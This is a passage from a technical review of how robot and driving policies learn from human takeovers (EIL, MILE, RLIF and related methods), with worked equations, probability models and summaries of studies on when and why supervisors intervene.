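EIL's gain was smoother driving. Its jerkiness, measured by how much the steering angle changes, was 38 percent lower than HG-DAgger's and not far above the human's. Spencer and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that HG-DAgger trained mostly on abrupt recoveries, while EIL also trained on the policy's own driving, with smooth stretches labeled good and swerves toward the wall labeled bad. Smoothness alone is a poor measure of quality, though, since behavioral cloning had the lowest jerkiness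 and kept hitting things. The published figures cover one corner and don't include the spread across repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of either difference was luck.

### A supervisor who cannot make up its mind

The human in that experiment had trained to take over at about the same level of danger each time. The 2020 article left inconsistent supervisors to future work. In the journal version, Spencer and colleagues tested one in CarRacing, a simple top-down video game in which a car follows a winding track.

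The supervisor was a neural network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. Its scores determined both its actions and when it took over. The scores were erratic, and two similar views of the track could get very different ones, so some bad states were labeled good enough and some good states were labeled bad. Spencer and colleagues regard this as a rough stand-in for a novice human.

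EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, and then both stopped improving. The learner could in principle have copied the supervisor's scoring exactly. It chose between steering left, right or straight, and it received the 8 internal features that the supervisor's network computed from the screen, so it only had to fit the final layer of 27 numbers. The lack of further improvement must therefore have come from the training data or from the way the methods used it. Mistaking the absence of a takeover for approval cannot be the whole explanation, because HG-DAgger also stopped improving and does not learn from the absence of a takeover at all.

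### When silence is not approval

People can let an AI continue for reasons unrelated to approval. *MILE* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for learning from the absence of a takeover without modeling why the person chose not to intervene.

The clearest case is a supervisor who is not watching. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area while the backup driver was watching television on her phone, as the *Preface to the Special Issue* of a journal on driver monitoring recounts. Under EIL's assumptions, every step of that drive would count as good enough because she did not take over. Less extreme lapses are common. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people supervising automation struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, and their minds can wander unintentionally.

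A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would detect a glance at the phone, but it would not show whether a driver who doesn't take over approves of what the car is doing. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car until an obstacle appeared in its path. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the obstacle (a car or a bag) while looking at it, although the researchers had explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own duties. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* attributes these crashes to the drivers' expectations. They saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

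Other faults are hard to see in time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulator where the automation failed without warning, for example by continuing toward a pedestrian it had not detected. In 32 of 218 such events, or about 15 percent, the driver never took over. Successful takeovers were rarer at night and when the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. A hidden hazard also left drivers with about a second less to spare. Three-quarters of the participants had a windshield display showing what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both, so these figures do not describe drivers who rely only on their view of the road.

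Such misses are a particular problem for EIL because they are systematic. If a policy drives badly at night or near parked cars, EIL would treat more of its bad driving as approved in those conditions, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) noticed that people supervising a simulated car in traffic sometimes did not react in time. At other times they saw the car slowly going wrong and seemed to wait to see if it would recover. Some took over too late to prevent a crash. EIL did poorly on the resulting data.

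Supervising automation may encourage people to wait before they intervene. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town both manually and with automation that steered and kept speed. They told the participants that the system could not detect hazards. Most people responded before a potential hazard became a real one when driving manually, but tended to respond afterward when the automation was on.

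If a person waits to see whether the car recovers, what their not taking over means depends on what happens next. If the car does recover, the person has approved of the outcome, which is different from approving the action that made a recovery necessary. EIL would label both that action and the recovery as good enough.

More direct evidence counts against the third assumption, that people take over as soon as the policy leaves a fixed region. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. They trained a reference policy for each task and used its action values to compare the robot's action with the best one available. The ratio of the two values was almost the same when people took over as when they didn't. However, takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the robot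 had stopped making progress or had lost ground.

If G contains the actions close enough to the best one, these people were not enforcing it. The assumption could still hold if the state included the last few seconds, so that "stuck for three seconds" became a state the supervisor does not tolerate. EIL's mathematics would allow that, but Q would have to score histories, which are far more varied than single moments. The result may also be specific to manipulation, where a stalled robot wastes time but does no harm. A driver heading for a wall has more reason to respond to the present moment.

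G may also vary between locations. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that drivers reliably overrode a speed controller in particular curves and left it alone in similar ones. A Q that scores a curve by its shape would get both approval and disapproval for the same behavior. Schwager and colleagues judged that methods like EIL need more consistent feedback than ordinary drivers give, and borrowed only the idea that the behavior shortly before a takeover is suspect. Their controller stored a separate speed profile for each location. When a driver pressed a pedal, it also changed up to three seconds of the profile before the press.

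In a simulator study with 43 people, the share of driving time with an override in effect fell from 55 to 23 percent. Everyone tried the unadapted system first, so practice could account for part of the drop. The system also learned from accidental interventions, and the drivers affected found this irritating and difficult to undo.

Suppose, then, that supervisors catch the mistake at step 60 in one episode out of three, and that in the other two the car happens to drift back into its lane. The same state-action pair now has two good-enough labels and one bad one. With the bare hinge losses, Q = B satisfies all three at no cost, so the labels do not settle the matter. With a margin of 1 on each side, the total loss for the pair is

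2·max(0, Q − B + 1) + max(0, B + 1 − Q)

which is 2 at Q = B − 1 and 4 at Q = B + 1. The lower value wins, and the mistake comes out approved. EIL with a margin in effect takes a majority vote, so it approves any mistake that people miss more often than they catch.

Schwager and colleagues propose learning only from interventions that a driver repeats over several drives. This would filter out accidental interventions, but it would also discard the single takeover in this example, which is the only evidence in the record that anything was wrong at step 60.

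## Why people take over when they do

If a learner treats every pass through step 60 without a takeover as a sign of approval, it has to weigh that sign by how readily the supervisor takes over. The driving was probably fine if a supervisor who takes over at the slightest doubt didn't intervene, but we learn very little if the supervisor hates touching the controls. The learner therefore needs a model of how likely the supervisor is to take over in each situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık propose one in *MILE* (model-based intervention learning).

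### The value gap and the cost of acting

Korkmaz and Bıyık imagine a robot moving quickly toward a jar on the edge of a countertop. Whether you intervene depends on what you expect the robot to do, and on how bad the result would be (a glass jar is worse than a plastic one). You also have to decide before you see the robot's next action. So the model compares the person's own choice with their prediction of the robot's:

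Δ = Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)]

Here a is the action the person would take, and the average is over the actions a′ they expect from the robot. Q is again an expected future reward, so a higher value is better, unlike in EIL.

Taking over is a nuisance, so the gap has to exceed some cost c. People also misjudge situations. Suppose their error is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and they take over whenever the gap plus the error exceeds c. Then

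P(takeover) = Φ(Δ − c)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below x. With c = 1, the chance of a takeover is 16 percent for a gap of 0, 50 percent for a gap of 1 and 98 percent for a gap of 3. Statisticians call this a probit model.

The learner doesn't know Q, but it can do without it if the person is a good but imperfect driver who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Under this "Boltzmann" assumption,

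ln π_H(a|s) − ln π_H(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

because the normalizing constant cancels. A gap of 2 means that the person would choose the better action e², or about 7.4, times as often as the worse one. Substituting probabilities for values gives a takeover rule that needs no reward function:

P(takeover | s) = E_a[Φ(E_a′[ln π_H(a|s) − ln π_H(a′|s)] − c)]

The outer average is over the person's own choices, which follow π_H, and the inner average is over π̂, the person's mental model of the robot.

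### Two networks and two losses

Both π_H and π̂ are unknown, so MILE trains a neural network for each. The network in the place of π_H is the robot's new policy, π_θ, since the aim is for the robot to act as the person would. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, training minimizes an equal mix of two losses:

J₁ = −mean[ν ln P̂ + (1 − ν) ln(1 − P̂)]

J₂ = −mean[ln π_θ(a_H | s)]

In J₁, ν is 1 at steps where the person is in control and 0 elsewhere, and P̂ is the predicted chance of a takeover. At a step where the person is not in control, a prediction of 0.16 adds a loss of 0.17 and a prediction of 0.84 adds 1.84. J₂ is HG-DAgger's behavior cloning loss, computed only on the corrections. When there are only a few possible actions, MILE uses a single loss that treats "no takeover" as one more action.

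Silence affects the policy through J₁. At a silent step, training can reduce J₁ by making the new policy more likely to choose what the person expected from the robot. At a takeover, it can reduce J₁ by making that choice less likely. Training could also reduce J₁ by changing the mental model, and the loss doesn't determine which network should change. On the real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık started the mental model from the same three runs they had shown the supervisor, which at least gives it a sensible starting point.

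In the running example, suppose that from step 61 the policy steers as well as anyone could, and that the person knows this. At step 75 the car is in a bad place, but the person could do no better than the policy, so the gap is zero. With c = 1, the predicted chance of a takeover is 16 percent, the same as for flawless driving on an empty road. If the person takes over anyway, J₁ pushes the policy away from what the person expected at step 75. Step 60 is a silent step, so J₁ treats the mistake there as approved. MILE models silence more carefully than EIL does, but it cannot trace a takeover back to an earlier action.

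### How well the model did

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, and using a robot arm to open a drawer, press a button and insert a peg. After a single round of at most 15 episodes, MILE did best on two tasks and tied for best on the other two. When they collected one episode at a time for the drawer and peg tasks, MILE matched the expert that was correcting it within ten rounds and then surpassed it. But the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so the results, like those of EIL's simulations, show what the method can do when its assumptions hold.

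A real person then supervised a physical robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole. MILE reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three episodes each, while HG-DAgger and the weighted-cloning methods barely improved.

The most direct test of the takeover model was a study with ten people on the same task. They were in control 30 to 40 percent of the time, so a rule that always predicts "no takeover" would be right at 60 to 70 percent of steps. MILE predicted their takeovers better than that rule and better than a plain neural network trained on earlier rounds. This is encouraging, though both baselines are fairly easy to beat.

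The researchers set c by hand rather than measuring it. In the simulations, they tuned it to keep takeovers below 30 percent of steps. They also adjusted the standard deviation of the normal distribution for each task, because log-probabilities of continuous actions can be very large. On the real arm, they used c = 70 and a standard deviation of 100. With those settings, a person who expects the robot to act exactly as they would still has a Φ(−0.7), or 24 percent, chance of taking over at every step. So c is better understood as a way to control the takeover rate than as an estimate of anyone's effort.

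### What silence proves

We can now work out how much a silent step is worth. Suppose the robot's action was either fine (a gap of 0) or bad (a gap of 2), that both were equally likely beforehand, and that the person predicts the robot correctly. The chance of silence is Φ(c) if the action was fine and Φ(c − 2) if it was bad. By Bayes' rule,

P(fine | silence) = Φ(c) / [Φ(c) + Φ(c − 2)]

For c = 1 this is 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.16) = 0.84. For c = 3 it is 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.841) = 0.54. That is only slightly better than chance, because a person who finds taking over that burdensome would probably have let the bad action pass too.

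With probability m, the person isn't looking and stays silent whatever happens, so the chance of silence becomes m + (1 − m)Φ(c − Δ).

| Cost c | Chance of not looking | Silence if fine | Silence if bad | P(fine given silence) | P(bad given takeover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

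When people are more reluctant to take over, their silence is weaker evidence that the driving was good, but a takeover is stronger evidence that something looked badly wrong. Inattention also weakens the evidence from silence. It doesn't change the evidence from a takeover if people are equally likely to look away from good and bad driving, because the factor 1 − m then cancels. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reaches a similar result for emergency stops that count as a penalty of 1. If people miss a fraction p of the occasions for a stop, the expected penalty shrinks to 1 − p, and the learning problem is otherwise the same. False stops do more harm than missed ones, because each false stop ends the episode and prevents anyone from seeing what would have followed.

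MILE's loss adds up the steps as if they were separate judgments, so a long silence can make it overestimate the probability that the driving was fine. Suppose the gap stays the same for 15 steps, with c = 3 and a person who never looks away. If each step were a separate judgment, 15 silent steps would raise that probability from 0.54 to 0.93. But 15 steps last only a second and a half, and someone looking at their phone at the start is probably still looking at it at the end. If there is a 30 percent chance that they miss the whole stretch, the probability rises only to 0.74.

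### The threshold moves

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people make each kind of error. Sixty people watched a robot arm put 64 shapes into colored holes and pushed the arm off course whenever they thought it needed correcting. The arm headed for the right place in 75 percent of trials for half of the people, and in 25 percent for the other half.

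| Robot | Failures that people let pass | Successes that people "corrected" |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Incompetent | 11.3% | 2.0% |

MILE's formula converts these rates into a gap between good and bad trials, Δ, and a cost, c. For the competent robot, Φ(−c) = 0.098 gives c = 1.3, and Φ(Δ − c) = 0.972 then gives Δ = 3.2. For the incompetent robot, Δ is almost the same, 3.3, but c is 2.1. On this reading, both groups were equally good at telling success from failure, but those with the incompetent robot waited for stronger evidence before they acted. Pushing the arm presumably took the same effort in both groups, so c must also include something like tolerance. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

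How reliably silence indicates success also depends on how competent the robot is. Wang and colleagues' error rates, combined with the share of trials that would have succeeded, imply that about 1 percent of uncorrected trials were failures with the competent robot and about 26 percent with the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues instead report 7.1 and 4.1 percent, and therefore warn against taking silence as endorsement when the robot is highly competent. The reported figures are hard to reconcile with their own error rates.

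Some people have no useful threshold for taking over. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people supervising a software agent that carried out 400 tasks on websites. They sorted the participants into four groups by style. One group took over often and traded control back and forth, one stepped in briefly and early, one took over late and finished the task themselves, and one was so hands-off that its data contained no takeovers to predict. For that last group, c is effectively infinite, so their lack of takeovers is not evidence about the agent's behavior. Guo and colleagues left the group out when they trained a model to predict takeovers, whereas EIL would have labeled all of the group's episodes good enough.

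One way to interpret an operator's silence is to check what happened next. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a tunnel-exploring robot to decide when to call its operator. When nobody answers, training penalizes the call as unnecessary if the robot makes progress anyway, and rewards it if the robot stays stuck. Silence therefore does not count as a sign that all was well. This works because the robot can measure its progress by the area it has explored, without relying on the operator's behavior.

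### Takeovers and lost progress

All the calculations so far assume that people react to the present moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this assumption among MILE's limits, noting that people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they step in. In the Q-OIL pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, takeovers followed stalled progress rather than single bad actions.

Eight participants, all familiar with remote control, each supervised all three tasks, for a total of 24 runs. They watched the robot arm from two camera angles and corrected it with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for 3D movement. The robot was learning throughout, so they saw it at every stage from clumsy to competent. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress as V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), the change in value over the last k steps, with V taken from the reference policy. For every participant and every task,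 progress was lower before takeovers than at other times.

This finding may partly reflect the participants' instructions, if they were told to do what the procedure describes, which is to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. The comparison with single actions is also somewhat uneven. The reward comes only at the end of the task and the discount γ is 0.99, so an action that wastes one step lowers the value by about one percent. Unless an action is disastrous, its value will be close to that of the best action, whether or not a person is about to take over. Losses over several steps add up, which makes them easier to detect with a statistical test and presumably easier for a person to notice.

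From these data Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that takes over with probability

- α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ
- β otherwise

The single setting that best predicted the human takeovers across all people and tasks was k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α about 0.6. Because the threshold δ is negative, a robot that stood still would have a progress of zero and would not cross it. The fitted rule therefore responds more to lost progress, such as a dropped object, than to a stall.

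On data held out from the fitting, the rule based on recent progress caught 61 percent of the takeover steps, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on how bad the current action was. Only 17.5 percent of the steps it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 11.4 percent for the action rule and 8.4 percent for guessing at random at the rate people took over. So recent progress predicts takeovers better than the last action does, but still poorly. Guo and colleagues had similar trouble predicting takeovers on web tasks. Their best model was given the whole history of each task and was right at 85.3 percent of steps. A rule that always predicts no takeover gets the same score, though the model did catch some takeovers.

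The simulated supervisor was meant for comparing learning algorithms without recruiting people each time. To test this use, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms on two tasks, then ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking, a Spearman rank correlation of 1.0, while the random and action-based supervisors did not. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But swapping two neighbors in the ranking would have lowered the correlation to 0.94, and two of the six algorithms hardly learned anything with real people, so their relative order may mean little. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the simulated success rates were right.

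### Corrections that don't correct

MILE assumes that people act because they can do better than the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this by estimating how many steps the robot would need to finish after a given action and dividing that by the number it would need after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for people's corrections and 1.91 for full demonstrations. The corrected stretches moved toward the goal more slowly than the reference policy in 83 percent of cases, and moved away from the goal in 30 percent. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

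Some of this may reflect taste more than skill. The person might grasp an object from the left where the robot eventually learns to grasp it from the right. Both strategies work, and the human corrections and the final policies succeeded at similar rates, around 70 to 80 percent. But the reference policy's value estimates came mostly from its own strategy, so they may be too low for a sound alternative. Either way, a learner that copies every correction can end up mixing parts of two strategies. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat corrections as hints about where to explore.

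People sometimes take over for reasons that have little to do with error. Participants in the web study sometimes stepped in because of a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste they thought to specify only when they saw the agent choosing another. Others took over in advance to keep control of a step that had gone wrong before. In both cases, the agent's last action was not a mistake given what it had been told.

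### Waiting to see if it recovers

Parents face the same decision when a child struggles with a buckle. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model a parent who doesn't know the child's chance of success and updates an estimate of it after each attempt. The estimate is α/(α + β), and every failure adds 1 to β (these are not the α and β of the progress rule). Waiting for another attempt subtracts r_c from the parent's reward. The child's success is worth r_success, and a takeover is worth less, r_takeover, because the child learns less from it.

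Because each failure can only lower the estimate, the solution reduces to a simple rule. The parent takes over once

α/(α + β) < r_c / (r_success − r_takeover)

Suppose a child's success is worth 10 points, a takeover is worth 5, and each wait subtracts 1. The parent then takes over when their estimate of the child's chance of success falls below a threshold of 0.2. For a parent who starts with α = β = 1, the estimate starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 with successive failures, so they take over after the fourth. If the parent is in a hurry and each wait subtracts 2, the threshold is 0.4 and they take over after the first failure.

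In this model, the last attempt before a takeover may be no worse than the earlier ones. The parent takes over because of a run of failures, and the timing depends as much on the parent's patience and optimism as on the child.

Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on hockey gear. Parents took over more on parts that children find slow, and less when a note had described dressing as a chance to learn or when they rated their child as skilled. The model reproduced this pattern, but the parents gave their ratings just after watching the child succeed or fail.

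Robot supervisors also wait, and experienced ones wait longer. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same four recordings of a robot exploring tunnels. Each person could step in once per recording by giving the robot a new destination. Everyone saw the same behavior until they stepped in, so any difference in timing had to come from the person. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually when the robot stopped or came close to an obstacle. Experts gave it time to free itself. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time."

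After a novice intervened, the robot did not explore a significantly larger area than it did without help, yet novices were as confident as experts. The size of these differences is uncertain because the expert group had only five people and the analysis treated each person's four runs as independent.

In one recording, the robot made a bad decision but didn't break down. At a junction, it entered a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. The robot was still moving, and most people seem to have taken this as a sign that all was well. A learner that treated the lack of correction as approval would have learned to waste time re-exploring tunnels.

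Parents took over more when they thought less of the child's skill, but people supervising the shape-placing robot were more tolerant when it was incompetent. Fatigue does not seem to explain this tolerance. The incompetent robot needed correcting three times as often, but people missed more failures in the first half of that experiment than in the second, and fatigue would produce the opposite pattern. A modeler therefore cannot yet assume that low expectations make people quicker to take over.

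### Which movements prompt a correction

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) returned to the shape-placing task with a larger dataset of 120 people, 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models, to predict whether and when a person would correct the arm. It received seven measurements at each time step, three of which compared the robot's movement with a natural or direct path to the correct hole. The others were the steadiness of the robot's direction, how clearly its motion revealed its destination, its distance from the hole, and an efficiency score of the kind that Boltzmann models use.

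The network predicted corrections more accurately with all seven measurements than with the efficiency score alone. Removing any one measurement made only a modest difference, so people seem to respond to several aspects of a movement at once. This counts against models like MILE, in which a single value gap determines whether a person takes over.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that people's decisions depend on what the robot did earlier. That is probably true, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of earlier behavior, because both versions of the network received the robot's whole planned path, including the part that a correction prevented. Testing the claim would require a third version that was given only one moment at a time. The Q-OIL pilot study is better evidence because it directly compared recent progress with the current action.

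One result seems to contradict that study. Wang and colleagues measured task progress by distance to the goal, and removing this measure improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections. They infer that people pay less attention to distance than to how the robot is moving.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because distance is a position, while the Q-OIL measure is a change over time. A gripper 20 centimeters from the hole may be approaching it or drifting away. The measurement closest to a rate of progress was whether the arm was heading straight for the hole, and removing that one did make predictions worse for corrections in the later part of the path. The arm also followed smooth planned paths, sometimes to the wrong place, so people had few stalls to react to. Extra information cannot hurt an ideal predictor, so if the network did better without distance,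 it had probably learned accidental patterns in the training data. That makes the result better evidence about the network than about people. Giving the network the change in distance over the past second would be a fairer test of the progress account.

Timing can also help a robot work out what the person wants. Suppose the arm passes over the blue hole on its way to the green one, and the person grabs it just as it leaves blue. A correction at that moment is more likely if blue was the right answer. Wang and colleagues combined this clue with the place where the person grasped the arm and the direction of their first push:

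P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 · P(grasp and push | goal)^0.2

Combining the two clues located the goal more accurately than using either alone, as long as the latest corrections were excluded. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people released the arm very close to the goal, so its final position already showed where the goal was.

Timing therefore helps most when corrections come early, but people often correct late. When the latest corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using the grasp and push alone. In the earlier study of the same task, people correcting an incompetent robot let it finish more than 95 percent of its path on average before touching it, unless its movements were deliberately misleading.

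## Blaming the last action: takeovers as negative reward

RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) penalizes the last action before a takeover. Even if people often take over late, under the right conditions this method still finds mistakes made much earlier. Reinforcement learning scores an action by everything that follows it, so a penalty at step 74 can lower the value of an action at step 60.

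Luo and colleagues built RLIF on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A passenger who can't drive can still tell that a car is leaving the road. RLIF therefore learns from the decision to take over and does not assume that the correction is worth copying.

### The reward rule

1. The policy acts while a person watches. The person can take over for several steps or only for a moment.
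2. If the person takes over at step t, the transition from step t − 1 to step t gets a reward of −1. All other transitions get 0, including those in which the person drives.
3. Every transition joins the dataset, whoever was in control.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and the process repeats.

In the running example, the action at step 74 gets a reward of −1 and every other action gets 0. The car gets no reward for reaching its destination.

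The algorithm has to be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not choose, such as those of the person or of earlier policies. Luo and colleagues used an existing algorithm, RLPD, without modifying it. RLIF changes only the rewards in the data.

### How the penalty reaches step 60

Suppose that after the mistake at step 60, nothing the policy does can prevent the takeover at step 75, and that no further takeover follows the handback. The learner estimates

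Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. At step 74 every action leads to the takeover, so V is −1. One step earlier it is −γ, then −γ², and at step 61 it is −γ¹³. The mistaken action at step 60 leads to step 61, so its Q is −γ¹⁴. A good action at step 60 would have avoided the takeover, so its Q is 0.

| Step | Q of the action taken | Q of the best alternative | Gap if γ = 0.9 | Gap if γ = 0.99 |
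|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −γ¹⁴ | 0 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 61 | −γ¹³ | −γ¹³ | 0 | 0 |
| 74 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The action at step 74 has the lowest value in the episode, but no alternative was better, so the policy has no reason to change it. A different action would have helped only at step 60. RLIF can therefore distinguish a bad action from a good action in a bad state, which EIL's window cannot do. With γ = 0.9, the difference in value between the actions at step 60 is small enough for estimation errors to hide it. Luo and colleagues used γ = 0.99.

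The result depends on the takeover being unavoidable after step 60. If a hard swerve at step 74 would have kept the person from taking over, V at step 74 would be 0, and so would the Q of every earlier action, including the mistake. The policy would learn to swerve but keep making the mistake. RLIF penalizes the last action that could have prevented the takeover, which may come well after the original mistake.

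Discounting also penalizes a late takeover less than an early one. When a takeover is inevitable, postponing it by ten steps reduces the penalty by 65 percent at γ = 0.9 and by 10 percent at γ = 0.99, so training favors policies that delay it.

### What the learner must have tried

The penalty moves back one step at a time, and only when the alternatives also have negative values. Suppose the learner keeps a table of Q values that all start at zero, and the car has three steering choices. After the first takeover, the choice made at step 74 has a Q of −1. The two untried choices still have a Q of 0, so V at step 74 is also 0, and step 73 gets no penalty. The person has to take over at least twice more in the same state before its V becomes negative. A neural network generalizes between similar actions and may need fewer takeovers, but it may also give a negative value to an untried swerve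 that would have worked.

Starting Q at zero also helps because no reward is above zero, so an untried action always looks at least as good as a penalized one. At the fork where HG-DAgger fails, the takeover comes right after the left turn, so that turn gets the −1. The right turn still has a Q of 0, so the policy tries it next.

Corrections give the learner more alternatives, because they show what happens when someone steers differently. But nobody takes over from the person, so every step of a correction gets a reward of 0, however clumsy it is. A poor correction leads to a negative reward only if it leaves the car in a position that soon results in another takeover.

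### What the state must contain

The calculation also requires takeovers to depend on what the log records as the state. Suppose the car wobbles at step 60, recovers by itself and looks normal at step 74, when a slow supervisor takes over. The −1 is then assigned to ordinary driving. If the car passes through that ordinary state in ten episodes and a takeover follows in one of them, the state's value is −0.1, whatever happened earlier. Wobbling and driving steadily both lead to that state, so the difference in value between them at step 60 disappears. A delay does much less harm if the car is still visibly in the wrong place when the person reacts, because the state then contains evidence of the mistake.

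Human takeovers tend to follow lost progress, which suggests that they depend on more than the present state. Their timing also varies when the scene is the same. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. In more than half of cases, the marked times differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At ten steps a second, a 3.3-second difference could move the −1 reward by 33 steps.

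### A bonus that rewards the mistake

Rewards propagate backward in the same way as penalties, which is a hazard for methods that treat a takeover as something positive. Teegavarapu and colleagues give their robot a bonus b for each step of human control, so that it will explore the places where people steer it. Take b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. From step 60, the bonuses for the 20 steps of the correction are worth

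0.1·γ¹⁵·(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ) ≈ 1.6

That is more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. The mistake would look like an excellent move because a correction follows it.

The remedy is to learn two value functions. One learns from the task reward alone. The other adds the bonus at the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first function, so the bonus cannot spread back to earlier steps. In a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with a single value function overestimated every state it had visited and got stuck, while a learner with two found its way to the goal. In simulated robot tasks, the version with two value functions performed about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one failed when the bonus was large.

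### A supervisor who judges better than they drive

To test RLIF without recruiting people, Luo and colleagues simulated a supervisor with two separate parts. A policy π_exp supplies the corrections, and a reference value function Q_ref determines when to give them:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here δ is the loss in value that the supervisor tolerates. With β = 0.95, the supervisor misses 5 percent of the bad actions and objects to 5 percent of the acceptable ones. In practice, Luo and colleagues found that comparing values by ratio worked better than by difference, and had the supervisor object when the policy's action was worth less than about 97 percent of the expert's. Keeping the two parts separate lets researchers simulate a person who drives badly but can recognize good driving.

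The tasks were to turn a pen with a robot hand and to make a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper move forward. The table gives success rates in percent for the pen. For the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert, and a policy can score higher. Each row label gives the skill of the policy that supplied the corrections, on the same scale.

| Task and skill of the corrections | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
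|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

Bad corrections barely lowered RLIF's scores on the walker and the hopper, while the methods that copy corrections did very badly. Behavioral cloning of the starting demonstrations alone scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper, so copying a weak supervisor's corrections was worse than having no supervisor. With the best corrections for the walker, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored higher than RLIF, at 113.

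The random takeovers are a control, since their timing contains no information about the task. RLIF did much worse with them on the pen. On the hopper, however, it still scored 75 with corrections from a policy that itself scored 15, though results varied widely between runs. It must have learned from something other than timing, probably the starting data, which contained demonstrations from a skilled policy (50 episodes for the pen and the hopper, 10 for the walker), all with a reward of 0. A learner penalized only for its own actions will tend to drift toward the demonstrations.

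Luo and colleagues also varied the quality of the supervisor's judgment. In the walker task with corrections of skill 20, RLIF scored 103 when Q_ref came from a policy of skill 110, 67 with one of skill 60, and 34 with one of skill 10. With corrections of skill 110 and the worst Q_ref, it averaged 79, with very large variation. So RLIF needs a supervisor who can judge the policy's actions well, rather than one who can perform the task well. The DAgger methods in the comparison didn't have the benefit of this judgment, because their supervisors took over at random or when the policy's action differed too much from their own. Part of RLIF's lead may therefore come from better information rather than a better way of learning.

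The theory makes the same trade. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V_exp that of the supervisor's own driving, and V_ref that of the policy behind their judgment. Luo and colleagues prove that RLIF's policy falls short of V* by at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the expert or the reference policy. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1, on a scale where the total reward can reach 100. Their corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V_exp, so it is never smaller. Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that one method always does better, though it does show how RLIF could surpass the person correcting it. The proof assumes a supervisor who is likely to object, in every state, to any action that loses more than δ.

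### Pegs and cloth

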